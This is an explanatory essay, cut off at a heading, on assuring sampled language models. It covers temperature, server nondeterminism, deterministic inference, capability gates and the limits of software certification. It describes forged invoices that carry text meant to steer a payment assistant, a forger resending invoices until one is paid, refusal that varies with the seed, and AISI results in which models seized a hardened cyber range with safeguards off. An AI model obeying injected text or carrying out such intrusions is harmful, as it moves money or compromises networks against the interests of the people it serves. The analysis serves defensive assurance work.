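# Assuring AI systems with random outputs, and gates for their dangerous capabilities

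## Random outputs, assurance and gates: the background

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It produces an answer piece by piece, and in ordinary use it chooses each piece partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. This hardly matters when a chatbot drafts birthday greetings, but it matters a good deal once companies connect such models to bank accounts and computer networks, because a model that handles a request well a thousand times may still get it wrong the next time.

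Engineers have long used evidence to establish that a machine or program will behave as it should, which they call assurance. For just as long, they have locked dangerous functions behind a condition, such as a second key or a countersignature. Both practices developed for systems whose behaviour someone had specified in advance. Because nobody specifies a language model's answers this way, how far either practice applies to language models is still partly an open question.

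A hypothetical company receives several thousand invoices a month by email and uses a payment assistant to process them. A language model reads each invoice, compares it with the accompanying purchase records, and writes a decision. Ordinary software then reads the decision. If the text has the form of a payment order, the software sends the order to the bank. Otherwise, it files a note for a clerk. The model produces only text, but the software acts on that text, so one wrong word can send money to the wrong account. The invoices also come from outsiders, some of whom may forge them or insert sentences meant to steer the model.

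### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation as a loop. The model takes the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software running the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, and appends it to the text. The loop repeats these steps with the longer text until the software draws a special token that marks the end of the answer, or the answer reaches a length limit.

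A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. The software divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax, so that a token with score $z_i$ gets the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A low temperature stretches the gaps between the scores and concentrates the probability on the leading token. A high one shrinks the gaps and spreads it out.

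Suppose the payment assistant receives an invoice that looks like last month's from the same supplier, except that the bank account has changed. It should hold the invoice. For simplicity, suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, "hold", "ask" and "pay", and the model gives them scores of 4, 2 and 0.

| Token | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
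| hold | 4 | 86.7% | 98.2% |
| ask | 2 | 11.7% | 1.8% |
| pay | 0 | 1.6% | 0.03% |

At temperature 1 the three exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, so the probability of "pay" is 1 in 63. At temperature 0.5 the scores double to 8, 4 and 0, the exponentials become 2,981, 54.6 and 1, and the probability of "pay" falls to about 1 in 3,000. Over a thousand such invoices, the company would make about sixteen wrong payments on average at the higher temperature, while at the lower one the chance of even one wrong payment is a little over one in four.

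As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one. By convention, at a setting of zero the software skips the random draw and always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. In the example, the model would then hold the invoice every time, although small numerical variations in the hardware can make even greedy answers differ.

Temperature controls how closely the output follows the model's ranking of the options, but it does not affect whether that ranking is right. A lower temperature is safer for this invoice because the model ranks the options correctly. If a forgery were good enough to reverse the scores, so that "pay" got 4 and "hold" got 0, the model would pay 86.7% of the time at temperature 1, 98.2% of the time at 0.5, and always under greedy decoding.

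The temperature setting can have a large effect on real models. Nazeri and colleagues repeatedly sampled one model's answers to a fixed prompt. They saw no harmful answers at temperature 0.7 and four at 1.0. In a separate test, on Microsoft's Phi-4 model, they computed a lower bound on the probability of a forbidden answer. The bound was about 4 in 10<sup>34</sup> at temperature 0.4 and about 2 in 10<sup>14</sup> at 1.0. The true probabilities may be far higher, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a test at one temperature is weak evidence about a product that runs at another.

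FINOS's *Non-Deterministic Behaviour*, an entry in a catalogue of AI risks for financial firms, gives the usual reason for tolerating randomness, which is that sampling makes the output more natural and varied. It also lists the problems for a bank: risk assessments that differ between identical cases, unreliable compliance checks, and faults that engineers struggle to reproduce because they come and go between runs.

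Customers often can no longer make this choice. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* state that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 return an error if a request sets the temperature to anything but its default. A thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5 models*, quotes a similar error message from a small GPT-5 model that accepts only a temperature of 1. A company that builds its payment assistant on one of these models has to accept that the assistant's outputs will be sampled.

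So far the arithmetic has covered a single token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed in the light of the tokens before it:

$$\Pr(y_1,\dots,y_L \mid x) = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \Pr(y_\ell \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{\ell-1})$$

Here $x$ is the request and $y_1$ to $y_L$ are the tokens of the answer. Suppose the toy model has a few more words, and it gives "in" a probability of 0.5 after "pay" and "full" a probability of 0.9 after "pay in". The answer "pay in full" then has a probability of 0.016 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.7%.

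Because each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, one unlikely draw near the beginning can change everything after it. In one experiment by Nazeri and colleagues, the meaningless fragment "IAA" had a very low probability but repeatedly appeared among the ten most probable tokens, and harmful text followed whenever it was drawn.

The probability that an answer is harmful in any way is the sum of the products for all the harmful answers. This sum is well defined but can't be calculated in practice, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and answers of 128 tokens give 10<sup>640</sup> possible answers to check. The sum is also rarely zero, since softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Some systems discard all but the few most probable tokens before drawing, but this does not guarantee a sum of zero either, as the Phi-4 floors above come from runs that kept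 only the top ten. Showing that the payment assistant will not pay the suspicious invoice therefore means arguing about how small a probability is without being able to calculate it.

### Assurance, certification and gates

Assurance, in the strict sense, is confidence, justified by evidence and argument, that a system has a stated property. The property must be specific enough to check, such as "the assistant never sends money to an account outside the approved list". "The assistant is safe" is too vague for any evidence to settle. Certification also requires an authorised body to formally find that the evidence meets a set standard, as aviation regulators do for airliner software. A certificate is no better than the standard behind it, and a company may have good grounds for confidence in its assistant without one.

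The argument is often presented in a document called a safety case. A 2024 blog post from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines this as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular context, such as a training run or a deployment. The claim covers only that context, so an argument that holds for an assistant limited to payments of £500 may fail if someone raises the limit to £500,000, even though the model is the same.

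A high-stakes capability is something a system can do whose misuse or failure could cause severe harm, such as moving large sums of money or breaking into computer networks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities, defines "Critical" as the highest level of cybersecurity capability. A model can reach this level in either of two ways. The first is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from beginning to end, given only a general goal.

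A gate is a mechanism that keeps an action or capability unavailable until some condition, called its trigger, is met. The company could put a gate between the model and the bank to block any payment above £5,000 until a clerk approves it. The trigger is the clerk's approval, and the model's text can cause a request to reach the gate but can't replace that approval. In computer security, a small trusted checker in that position has long been called a reference monitor.

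Commercial gates already exist, both for single actions and for whole models. According to Anthropic's notes, since October 2026 the web-fetching tool in its managed agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps on Anthropic's servers) has opened an address only if that address has already appeared in certain parts of the session, such as a user's message or a list of search results. If an address appears only in the model's own output, the tool returns an error. This is meant to make it harder for a manipulated model to send data out inside a web address it has written. In November the company released two models with the same capabilities, Claude Fable 5.2 for customers generally and Claude Mythos 5.2 only for organisations that have passed one of its verification programmes. The trigger for this second gate is the customer's verification status, which Anthropic establishes before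 the first request arrives.

### What models could do by late 2026

These arrangements have become urgent because the gated capabilities have grown quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. In one internal test, the model had found two flaws unknown to the software's maintainers and used both in an attack.

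On 1 December AISI published its own results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes a test on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that experts build for attack exercises. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in, and its defences were stronger. The models were told to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems and received no further guidance. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra at 15.4 hours and $168. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

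The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off. The machines were running automated protection, but no security staff were watching the network or responding to alarms, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. Help Net Security reported that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He still thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks unaided.

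The model itself is able to break into the simulated network, and the developer's safeguards keep members of the public from using that ability. Those safeguards work only where the developer controls access to the model. Haigh expected comparable abilities to appear during 2027 in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step range easier than Zero Energy. AISI recorded that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts, though the model and the task were the same each time. At that rate, a tester who ran the exercise once would have had a seven in ten chance of concluding that the model could not do it. In the December test, by contrast, GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy in all twelve of its attempts. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, about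 a third of the median, so it was evidently not repeating the same steps each time. A model whose tokens are chosen at random can still reach the same outcome very consistently, and that outcome may be harmful.

### Two questions about the payment assistant

The company's auditor, asked to approve the payment assistant, can test the model and examine the system around it. To test the model, the auditor can feed it genuine and forged invoices, count the wrong decisions, and try to infer how often it will go wrong on new invoices. The system around it includes the software that turns text into payment orders, the list of approved accounts, the £5,000 limit and the clerk. Most of this is conventional software that the auditor can inspect line by line, and a properly enforced limit holds whatever the model writes. But the limit does not stop a wrong payment of £4,000 to an approved account, and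 the clerk can approve a forged invoice.

The first question is what anyone can show about the model, given that nobody can compute the combined probabilities of the draws that produce its answers. The second is what anyone can show about the system around the model, given that the model may write the wrong thing on any particular invoice.

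## Where the randomness comes from, and why removing it does not make a model predictable

Suppose the payment assistant holds a suspicious invoice on Monday and pays a nearly identical one on Tuesday. Sampling may be the cause, if the software happened to draw an unlikely word on Tuesday. Or the server's arithmetic may have come out slightly differently, by just enough to change which word had the highest score. Or a difference between the invoices that should not matter, such as the order of two lines, may have changed the model's scores.

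Engineers can remove both sampling and numerical variation. The model is then deterministic, so it gives the same answer whenever the request and the settings are the same. Small changes in the input can still change the answer. Although this sensitivity is not randomness, an auditor who has to predict what the assistant will do with next month's invoices faces much the same uncertainty as before.

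### Why temperature zero still varies on a shared server

Commercial services often give different answers to the same request at temperature zero, although that setting should always produce the same answer. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, traces most of the variation to the way servers share their hardware.

The explanation starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits together with a scale. A format that keeps three digits rounds the sum of 1,230 and 23.4 from 1,253.4 to 1,250. The computer rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three digits, adding 1,000, 4, 4 and 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because rounding removes each 4 in turn. Adding them in two pairs gives 1,000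 and 8, which sum to 1,010 after rounding. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers that should sum to zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals.

A language model computes each score by adding up thousands of products, and the order of those additions depends on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes many customers' requests together in a batch. Small programs called kernels carry out each mathematical operation on the chip, and they divide the work differently for different batch sizes. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a kernel that adds four numbers for each request on a chip with two processing units. If the batch holds one request, the kernel keeps both units busy by having each add one pair of numbers, then combines the two results. If the batch holds four requests, there is enough work for both units without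 splitting the sums, so each unit takes whole requests and adds their numbers from left to right. With the numbers above, the same request would get 1,010 on a quiet server and 1,000 on a busy one.

Many engineers had instead blamed the unpredictable order in which a chip's parallel units finish. Thinking Machines Lab found that this hardly matters for language models, because their kernels add numbers in a fixed order for any given batch. Multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times gave exactly the same result each time. The server therefore produces the same outputs if it receives exactly the same set of requests. But a customer controls only one of those requests, and everyone else's traffic sets the batch size.

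*BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports an exception to this account. A model running on an Nvidia H100 chip gave different answers to the same prompt even when it handled one request at a time, so that the batch could not vary. The cause was a standard library for one of the model's operations, and switching it off stopped the variation. In one case, a token's score fell from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th step, which was enough to put another token ahead of it.

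Differences this small matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. Near-ties are rare at any one step, but an answer has hundreds of steps, and one changed token can change all the later ones. Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". When the company repeated the experiment with kernels that always add in the same order, all 1,000 answers were the same.

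In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern across 350 varied requests, which they ran first one at a time and then under normal load. The two versions of an answer typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch they rarely agreed again for more than a token or two.

Both answers about Feynman's birthplace are correct, and much of this variation is equally harmless, but some of it is not. Qi and colleagues report that changing the shape of the batch for 188 requests that required the model to call a software function changed the call in two of them. That is about 1%, from a small test, but a function call can do things like send a payment. In their wider tests, they kept the batch size fixed and changed only the other requests in the batch, and ordinary serving gave identical answers in about 53% of pairs of runs.

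### The remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to make every kernel batch-invariant, so that a request gets the same result whatever the size of its batch and whatever else is in it. Zhao and colleagues define the property as follows. Let $F_n$ be the kernel's computation on a batch $X$ of $n$ requests, and $F_m$ its computation on another batch $X'$ of $m$ requests. The kernel is batch-invariant if

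$$x_i = x'_j \;\Rightarrow\; F_n(X)_i = F_m(X')_j$$

for all batch sizes and positions. In words, if request $i$ in one batch is the same as request $j$ in the other, their results are the same down to the last bit.

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they have to add numbers in the same order whatever the load. In the example with two processing units, a kernel that always splits the sum does needless work when the server is busy, and one that never splits it leaves a unit idle when the server is quiet. Thinking Machines Lab's first, unoptimised version took 55 seconds for a job that ordinarily takes 26. An improved kernel for one of the operations reduced that to 42 seconds. The two main open-source programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, have since added batch-invariant modes. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's mode cut throughput by between 24% and 36% when it processed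 large jobs offline. The mode also slows requests that don't need repeatable answers. When only one of eleven simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, total output fell from 931 tokens a second to 415.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels into its software for training and use. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two kernels for attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones. One handles work that fills the chip, and the other handles the work left over. DeepSeek wrote the second to add numbers in the same order as the first. It calls the remaining overhead negligible but gives no overall figure.

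Other systems keep the fast ordinary kernels and rely on the fact that most such kernels treat every position in a batch alike, so a request's result changes only if the shape of the batch changes. LLM-42, from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, generates a few dozen tokens with the ordinary kernels and then recomputes them in a batch of fixed shape. It releases the tokens that match, discards everything after the first mismatch, and continues from there. More than half of requests needed no correction, and operators can turn on checking for selected requests only.

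CoRun, the system of Zhao and colleagues, fixes the batch shape in advance. It reads each prompt separately, then writes all the answers in a batch that always has 256 slots, with dummy tokens in the empty ones. For a batch of 32 requests, one step of writing took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones and 32.6 with CoRun. The dummy tokens waste more computation when fewer requests are active. With a single active request, CoRun was slower than batch-invariant kernels once the batch had more than 64 slots. BlockLock avoids some of this waste by reading prompts together, each in a row of fixed width, so that the other requests can change without altering the shape of the kernels' input.

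A product's "deterministic mode" may not remove all variation. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang with two small models, varying the batch size and how the server split long prompts and reused earlier work. With Google's Gemma3-4B, all four configurations tested produced some mismatched scores under every kind of variation. In one configuration, scores computed while writing a text matched those computed while reading the same text in only 5 of 384 cases. Mismatched scores do not necessarily change the chosen token, and the developers had mostly designed these modes to handle only changes in batch size. Even so, the auditor would need evidence that a mode is deterministic, as for any other claim.

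Vosti supplies that evidence with a computer-checked mathematical proof. One part shows that the server passes each kernel the right text for each request, however it schedules the work. The other shows that the kernels perform the same operations in the same order. The server software is about 14,000 lines long, and its proof is about 65,000. The proof assumes that some things work correctly, including the compiler and the chip. In tests on seven models, Vosti's scores matched in all 5,488 comparisons.

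| Approach | Speed in its developers' tests | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant kernels (Thinking Machines Lab) | 42 seconds, against 26 for ordinary vLLM | Slow down every request |
| LLM-42 (Gond and colleagues) | 911 tokens a second, against 931 for ordinary SGLang, when one request in 11 needs determinism | Cost rises with the share of requests that need it |
| CoRun (Zhao and colleagues) | 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant kernels | Wasteful on a quiet server |
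| Vosti (Qin and colleagues) | Writes 1.4 to 3.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but slower than ordinary vLLM | Runs on a single chip |
| BlockLock (Qi and colleagues) | 5.4% to 6.9% slower than ordinary vLLM | Batch size must stay fixed |

The rows cannot be ranked against each other, because each team used its own models, hardware and workload. CoRun's developers designed it for hundreds of requests at a time, but Qi and colleagues ran their own imitation of it with only four, and it took more than three times as long as BlockLock.

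Numerical variation is therefore a solvable engineering problem, and the overhead of solving it has fallen quickly since 2025. But the guarantees of CoRun, Vosti and BlockLock all lapse when the hardware or software version changes, and a company that rents its model from a provider cannot install any of these systems itself.

### Why a repeatable answer is not a predictable one

If the provider does install one, it would have what Qin and colleagues define as a deterministic inference system. An inference system (the software and hardware that run a model) is deterministic if two requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state get identical scores and tokens at every position both runs reach, whatever else the server is doing. The sampler state includes the seed, a number from which the software generates all its "random" draws. The definition therefore allows sampling,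 provided the software can repeat the draws. Zhao and colleagues tested this at a temperature of 0.6 with a fixed seed. On each of three models, they ran 32 prompts first alone and then in a batch of 32. Every answer matched, although the test covered only the first eight tokens of each.

Under this definition the answer is a function of the request $x$ and the seed $s$:

$$y = g(x, s)$$

Running the system once on an invoice reveals the value of $g$ only for that invoice and that seed. To predict the decision on a new invoice, the auditor needs to know something about how $g$ behaves across invoices, for example that its output never changes when a supplier rewords a covering note. A cryptographic hash function is an extreme example of a function without such helpful regularities. It always turns the same text into the same short code, but its designers make sure that nobody can tell how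 the code will change when one letter does, except by running the function. Language models behave far more regularly than hash functions, but nobody has a rule that gives their answers in advance.

Rewording an input can quite often change a deterministic model's answer. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on four standard language tasks, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing. It also tested them on items rewritten in ways that should have left the correct answers unchanged. With greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling, Claude's accuracy on the rewritten items was 79% to 82% of its accuracy on the originals, depending on the task. The models date from Llama 2 to GPT-4o, and some of the rewrites were deliberately confusing, so the loss may be smaller for a current model reading ordinary invoices, but a batch-invariant kernel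 could not repair it.

Fixing the seed does not reduce the risk of a bad draw either. In the earlier example, the model gave "pay" a probability of 1 in 63 for a suspicious invoice at temperature 1. Suppose the software turns the seed into a number between 0 and 1, and writes "pay" if the number falls in the top sixty-third of that range. With a fresh seed for each invoice, a thousand such invoices lead to about sixteen wrong payments. If the company instead uses one seed for everything, and all thousand invoices get the same scores, the number is the same every time. The assistant then wrongly pays all thousand invoices for 1 seed in 63, and none of them for the other seeds.

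The average over all seeds is still about sixteen, but the errors now occur together, so an auditor who happens to test with a good seed sees none of them. The errors would not line up this neatly with real invoices, which get different scores and whose answers each have the deciding word at a different point. Still, the company would be wrong to treat a clean test with one seed as evidence about another. For the same reason, a model may refuse a harmful request under one seed and comply under the next.

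Greedy decoding removes the 1-in-63 risk for this invoice only because the model ranks "hold" first. A consistent system can still be wrong. Qin and colleagues give the absurd example of software that returns zero for every score and the same token at every step, which perfectly satisfies their definition of consistency. They prove that Vosti is consistent, but state that this does not establish that it computes the right answers.

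Determinism does make a model predictable in one situation, when the possible inputs form a short, closed list and someone can run them all and keep the results. A firm that uses a deterministic model to translate 500 standard letters could check each translation once and rely on it as long as nothing in the system changed. Without determinism, even that exhaustive test would leave some doubt. But the payment assistant reads whatever outsiders send. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>2500</sup> possible texts of 500 tokens, which is far too many to test, and a forger can choose among them.

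### What determinism is good for

Determinism helps engineers investigate failures. Suppose the company discovers in June that the assistant paid a forged invoice in March. An engineer who reruns the invoice on an ordinary server may see the assistant hold it this time, even at temperature zero, and learn very little. On a deterministic system with the same seed, the assistant repeats the mistake. The engineer can delete the covering note and rerun the request. If the payment order disappears, something in the note was responsible. On an ordinary server, each comparison would take many runs, because a single changed answer could be chance.

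The same property makes it easier to test changes. If the company rewrites the assistant's instructions and reruns ten thousand old invoices, any changed decision is due to the new instructions. Gond and colleagues say this kind of regression testing, model evaluations and safety audits need exact repeatability, but they see little need for it elsewhere.

Developers also use determinism when they build models. *DeepSeek-V4* says that it helps researchers find the cause when the model's measured error suddenly jumps during training. It can also help in reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training software adjusts it according to how good they are. The software that generates the answers usually computes slightly different probabilities for the same text than the training software does. In one experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, this mismatch made the model's performance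 collapse partway through training. Training went smoothly when the two gave identical results, although a standard statistical correction also prevented the collapse.

Repeatability lets outsiders do one kind of audit without understanding the model. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, argues that nobody can audit a trillion-parameter model by reading it, so the only available check is whether the claimed inputs produce the claimed outputs. Hatta mainly discusses how developers train models, but the same reasoning applies to a single decision. If the company keeps the invoice, the seed and the settings, an auditor can rerun the request and confirm that the model gave the logged answer.

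A successful replay shows where a decision came from, but the decision may still be a bad one. Replay also depends on the provider keeping the old model and software available. Joshi and colleagues point out that providers may change the model behind a name without notice. They cite OpenAI's 2024 documentation, in which the company offered customers a seed and an identifier for the system's configuration but promised only "mostly consistent" results.

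### The case against deterministic running

Joshi and colleagues think removing randomness is misguided as a general policy. They argue that a language model is a probability distribution over answers, and a system that always returns one answer hides the rest of the distribution. Reasoning suffers, because some of the best methods sample several solutions and take the most common result. Abilities that appear in some of a model's samples may not show up in its single greedy answer. Safety tests also miss harmful answers that are possible but not the most likely.

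They propose two weaker goals than identical bits. Distributional reproducibility means that the frequencies of different answers stay the same from one set of runs to another. Semantic stability means that the meaning or the decision stays the same even if the wording varies. Semantic stability is closer to what the payment company needs, because it doesn't matter whether the assistant writes "account changed" or "new bank details" in its note as long as the money stays where it is.

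Their main evidence on rewording is a second set of runs in the experiment with 17 models. They took a majority vote over ten answers drawn at a temperature of 0.7, instead of using one greedy answer. For each task, they computed a robustness ratio by dividing the average accuracy on three sets of rewritten items by the accuracy on the originals. Claude's ratio rose from 0.79–0.82 with greedy decoding to 0.85–0.91 with the vote. They found an improvement for almost every model and task.

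This comparison does not isolate the effect of randomness, because one method gets ten answers and the other gets one. The gain is also a little puzzling, because if a model answers with a single letter, the most common letter in a large sample is the most probable one, which greedy decoding picks anyway. The gain probably depends on the text the models wrote before answering, which can take different routes in different samples. If so, the result supports voting over several attempts, which is compatible with determinism. On a system like CoRun, a company that fixes ten seeds and takes the majority answer will get the same ten answers, and so the same majority, every time. Joshi and colleagues treat "deterministic" as if it meant "greedy", but batch-invariant kernels make the scores repeatable at any temperature, and a company can still choose how to draw from them.

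Their safety argument is stronger. An auditor who tests the assistant only at temperature zero will never see it output "pay", which has a 1-in-63 chance at temperature 1. It makes sense to test the assistant the way the company will run it, with many seeds if the company will use many.

Joshi and colleagues also observe that determinism makes an attack reliable once someone has found it. A forger who discovers an invoice that the assistant pays can send it again next month with the same result. Sampling gives only limited protection, since the forger can keep trying. If each copy of an invoice has a 1-in-63 chance of being paid, a forger who sends a hundred copies has about an 80% chance that the assistant pays at least one, whereas greedy decoding would hold all hundred. Whether sampling or greedy decoding is safer depends on whether the model's most likely output is the right one.

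The disagreement is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Joshi and colleagues accept that deterministic modes are essential for debugging and regression testing, but they object to making them the default for testing and everyday use. The company could avoid most of the conflict by making the arithmetic repeatable and recording the seed for each request. It could then test the assistant on many seeds to estimate how often the assistant fails, and still reproduce any failure exactly.

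## What the certification of conventional software rests on

To certify the software that flies an airliner, engineers rely mainly on detailed written requirements and on code that people can read and check against them. The software is also deterministic, but determinism has never allowed engineers to say how often it will fail, and they do not measure its failure rate before certification. Its certification therefore does not show that random outputs would rule certification out. A language model has few such requirements and little code that people can check in this way, whether or not its outputs are random.

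### How engineers assure aircraft software

Developers of airliner software mostly follow DO-178C, a standard that the American industry body RTCA published in 2011 and regulators in the United States and Europe accept. They first assign the software a level based on how bad its failure could be. Level A is for software whose failure could cause a crash. Levels B, C and D cover hazardous, major and minor failures, and level E covers software that has no effect on safety. The level determines how much evidence the developer must produce. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for level A, 69 for B, 62 for C, 26 for D and none for E.

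The evidence starts with requirements. High-level requirements state what the software must do, and low-level requirements break these down in enough detail for a programmer to write the code without further information. The developer records links from each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and from each piece of code back to a requirement, which exposes any code that meets no requirement.

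Suppose the payment company had its gate built this way. One requirement might be that the gate releases a payment only if the account is on the approved list and either the amount is at most £5,000 or a clerk has approved the payment. The programmer turns this into one line of code with three conditions. A tester writes tests from the requirement, and a tool records which parts of the code those tests exercised. This measure is called structural coverage.

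At level C, the tests must run every statement in the code at least once. At level B, every decision must also come out both ways, so the gate must release at least one payment and block at least one. Level A adds a demanding criterion called modified condition/decision coverage, under which the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough for this gate:

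| Test | Account on list | £5,000 or less | Clerk approved | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | release |
| B | no | yes | no | block |
| C | yes | no | no | block |
| D | yes | no | yes | release |

Tests A and B would satisfy level B, but both would still pass if the programmer had accidentally reversed the last condition, so that the gate treated a missing approval as an approval. Test C would catch the mistake, because the gate would release a large payment that no clerk had approved.

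If the tests don't run some of the code, the developer has to find out why. A test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may serve no purpose. People also review the requirements, the code and the tests, and at level A someone other than the author must check 30 of the 71 objectives. The DO-333 supplement lets developers replace some reviews and tests with a mathematical proof that the code meets a requirement for every possible input.

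Structural coverage would reveal almost nothing about the payment assistant's language model. The program that runs the model is fairly short and performs much the same multiplications for every request, so a single genuine invoice would exercise nearly all of it. Whether the assistant holds a forged invoice or pays it depends on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets by training it on data. No requirement corresponds to any particular weight, so requirements can't be linked to weights or weights to requirements.

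### Integrity levels in industry

Outside aviation, many industries use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) and, unlike DO-178C, attaches failure probabilities to them. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, lists the limits:

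| Level | Function that acts on demand: failures per demand | Function that runs continuously: failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | under 1 in 10 | under 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | under 1 in 100 | under 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | under 1 in 1,000 | under 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | under 1 in 10,000 | under 1 in 100 million |

These failure rates apply to a complete safety function, which always includes some hardware, and only to its "random" failures, such as a worn-out relay. As Ladkin points out, IEC 61508 classes software failures as "systematic" and sets no numerical requirement for them. For software, the integrity level instead determines how strongly the standard recommends various development techniques.

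An annex to the standard does offer guidance on judging existing software by its operating record. For 95% confidence in software that performs a continuous SIL 3 function, the record would need about 30 million hours of operation without a failure, or more than 3,000 years for a single copy. Ladkin considered a company that has 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to use it in such a function. Even that record would probably not be enough, because the company would have to show that the system will receive the same mix of inputs in its new use as in its old ones.

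### Failure rates that nobody could measure

Littlewood (2000) argues in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that it is misleading to call software failures "systematic". A program that fails on an input will fail on it every time until someone removes the fault. But nobody knows when that input will next arrive, so engineers need probabilities to describe when the program will fail. Littlewood adds that many software failures are hard to reproduce because they depend on what other programs are doing on the same computer. Language models on shared servers have a similar problem.

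Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how much testing it would take to measure such probabilities. The authors, both at NASA, let $p$ be the probability that the program fails on the next input. If it receives $K$ inputs an hour for $t$ hours, the probability of at least one failure is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^{Kt} \approx 1-e^{-Ktp}$$

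The program itself is deterministic, and $p$ reflects only the chance that the next input is one it gets wrong. On average, a tester has to try $1/p$ inputs to see one failure. If each test takes a time $R$, the expected test time is

$$D = \frac{R}{p} \approx \frac{RKt}{P}$$

A flight-control program might receive ten inputs a second, and testing it in real time takes a tenth of a second per input, so $RK$ is 1. If the probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be one in a billion, the formula gives 10 hours divided by 10<sup>-9</sup>, which is 10<sup>10</sup> hours, or about 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli note that testers of such expensive systems can rarely afford more than ten copies. A single failure would also give only a poor estimate of the failure rate.

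Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider the usual aviation requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The target needs to be this strict because aircraft fly for a great many hours. Even when it is met, a single critical system on a fleet of 1,000 aircraft can still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

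The formula does allow an exception for a system that receives inputs rarely and is quick to test. Butler and Finelli calculated the test time for the same reliability target with slower rates of input, assuming that each test still takes a tenth of a second:

| Inputs received in use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 31.7 years |
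| 1 a day | 1.32 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

They warn against taking much comfort from this. The application sets the input rate, and a tester can't lower it. Systems that receive fewer inputs usually take longer to process each one, and someone has to check whether each answer is right.

The payment assistant is closer to this exception than a flight computer is. Suppose it handles 36,000 invoices a year at two seconds each, and the company will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of any wrong payment in a year. The formula gives a test time of 72 million seconds, or 2.3 years. Copies of a model are easy to run in parallel, so a hundred could finish in a little over eight days. But the test needs 36 million realistic invoices and the right decision for each, and even a test with no failures would not rule out a somewhat higher failure rate than the company wants.

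### Attempts to get round the limit

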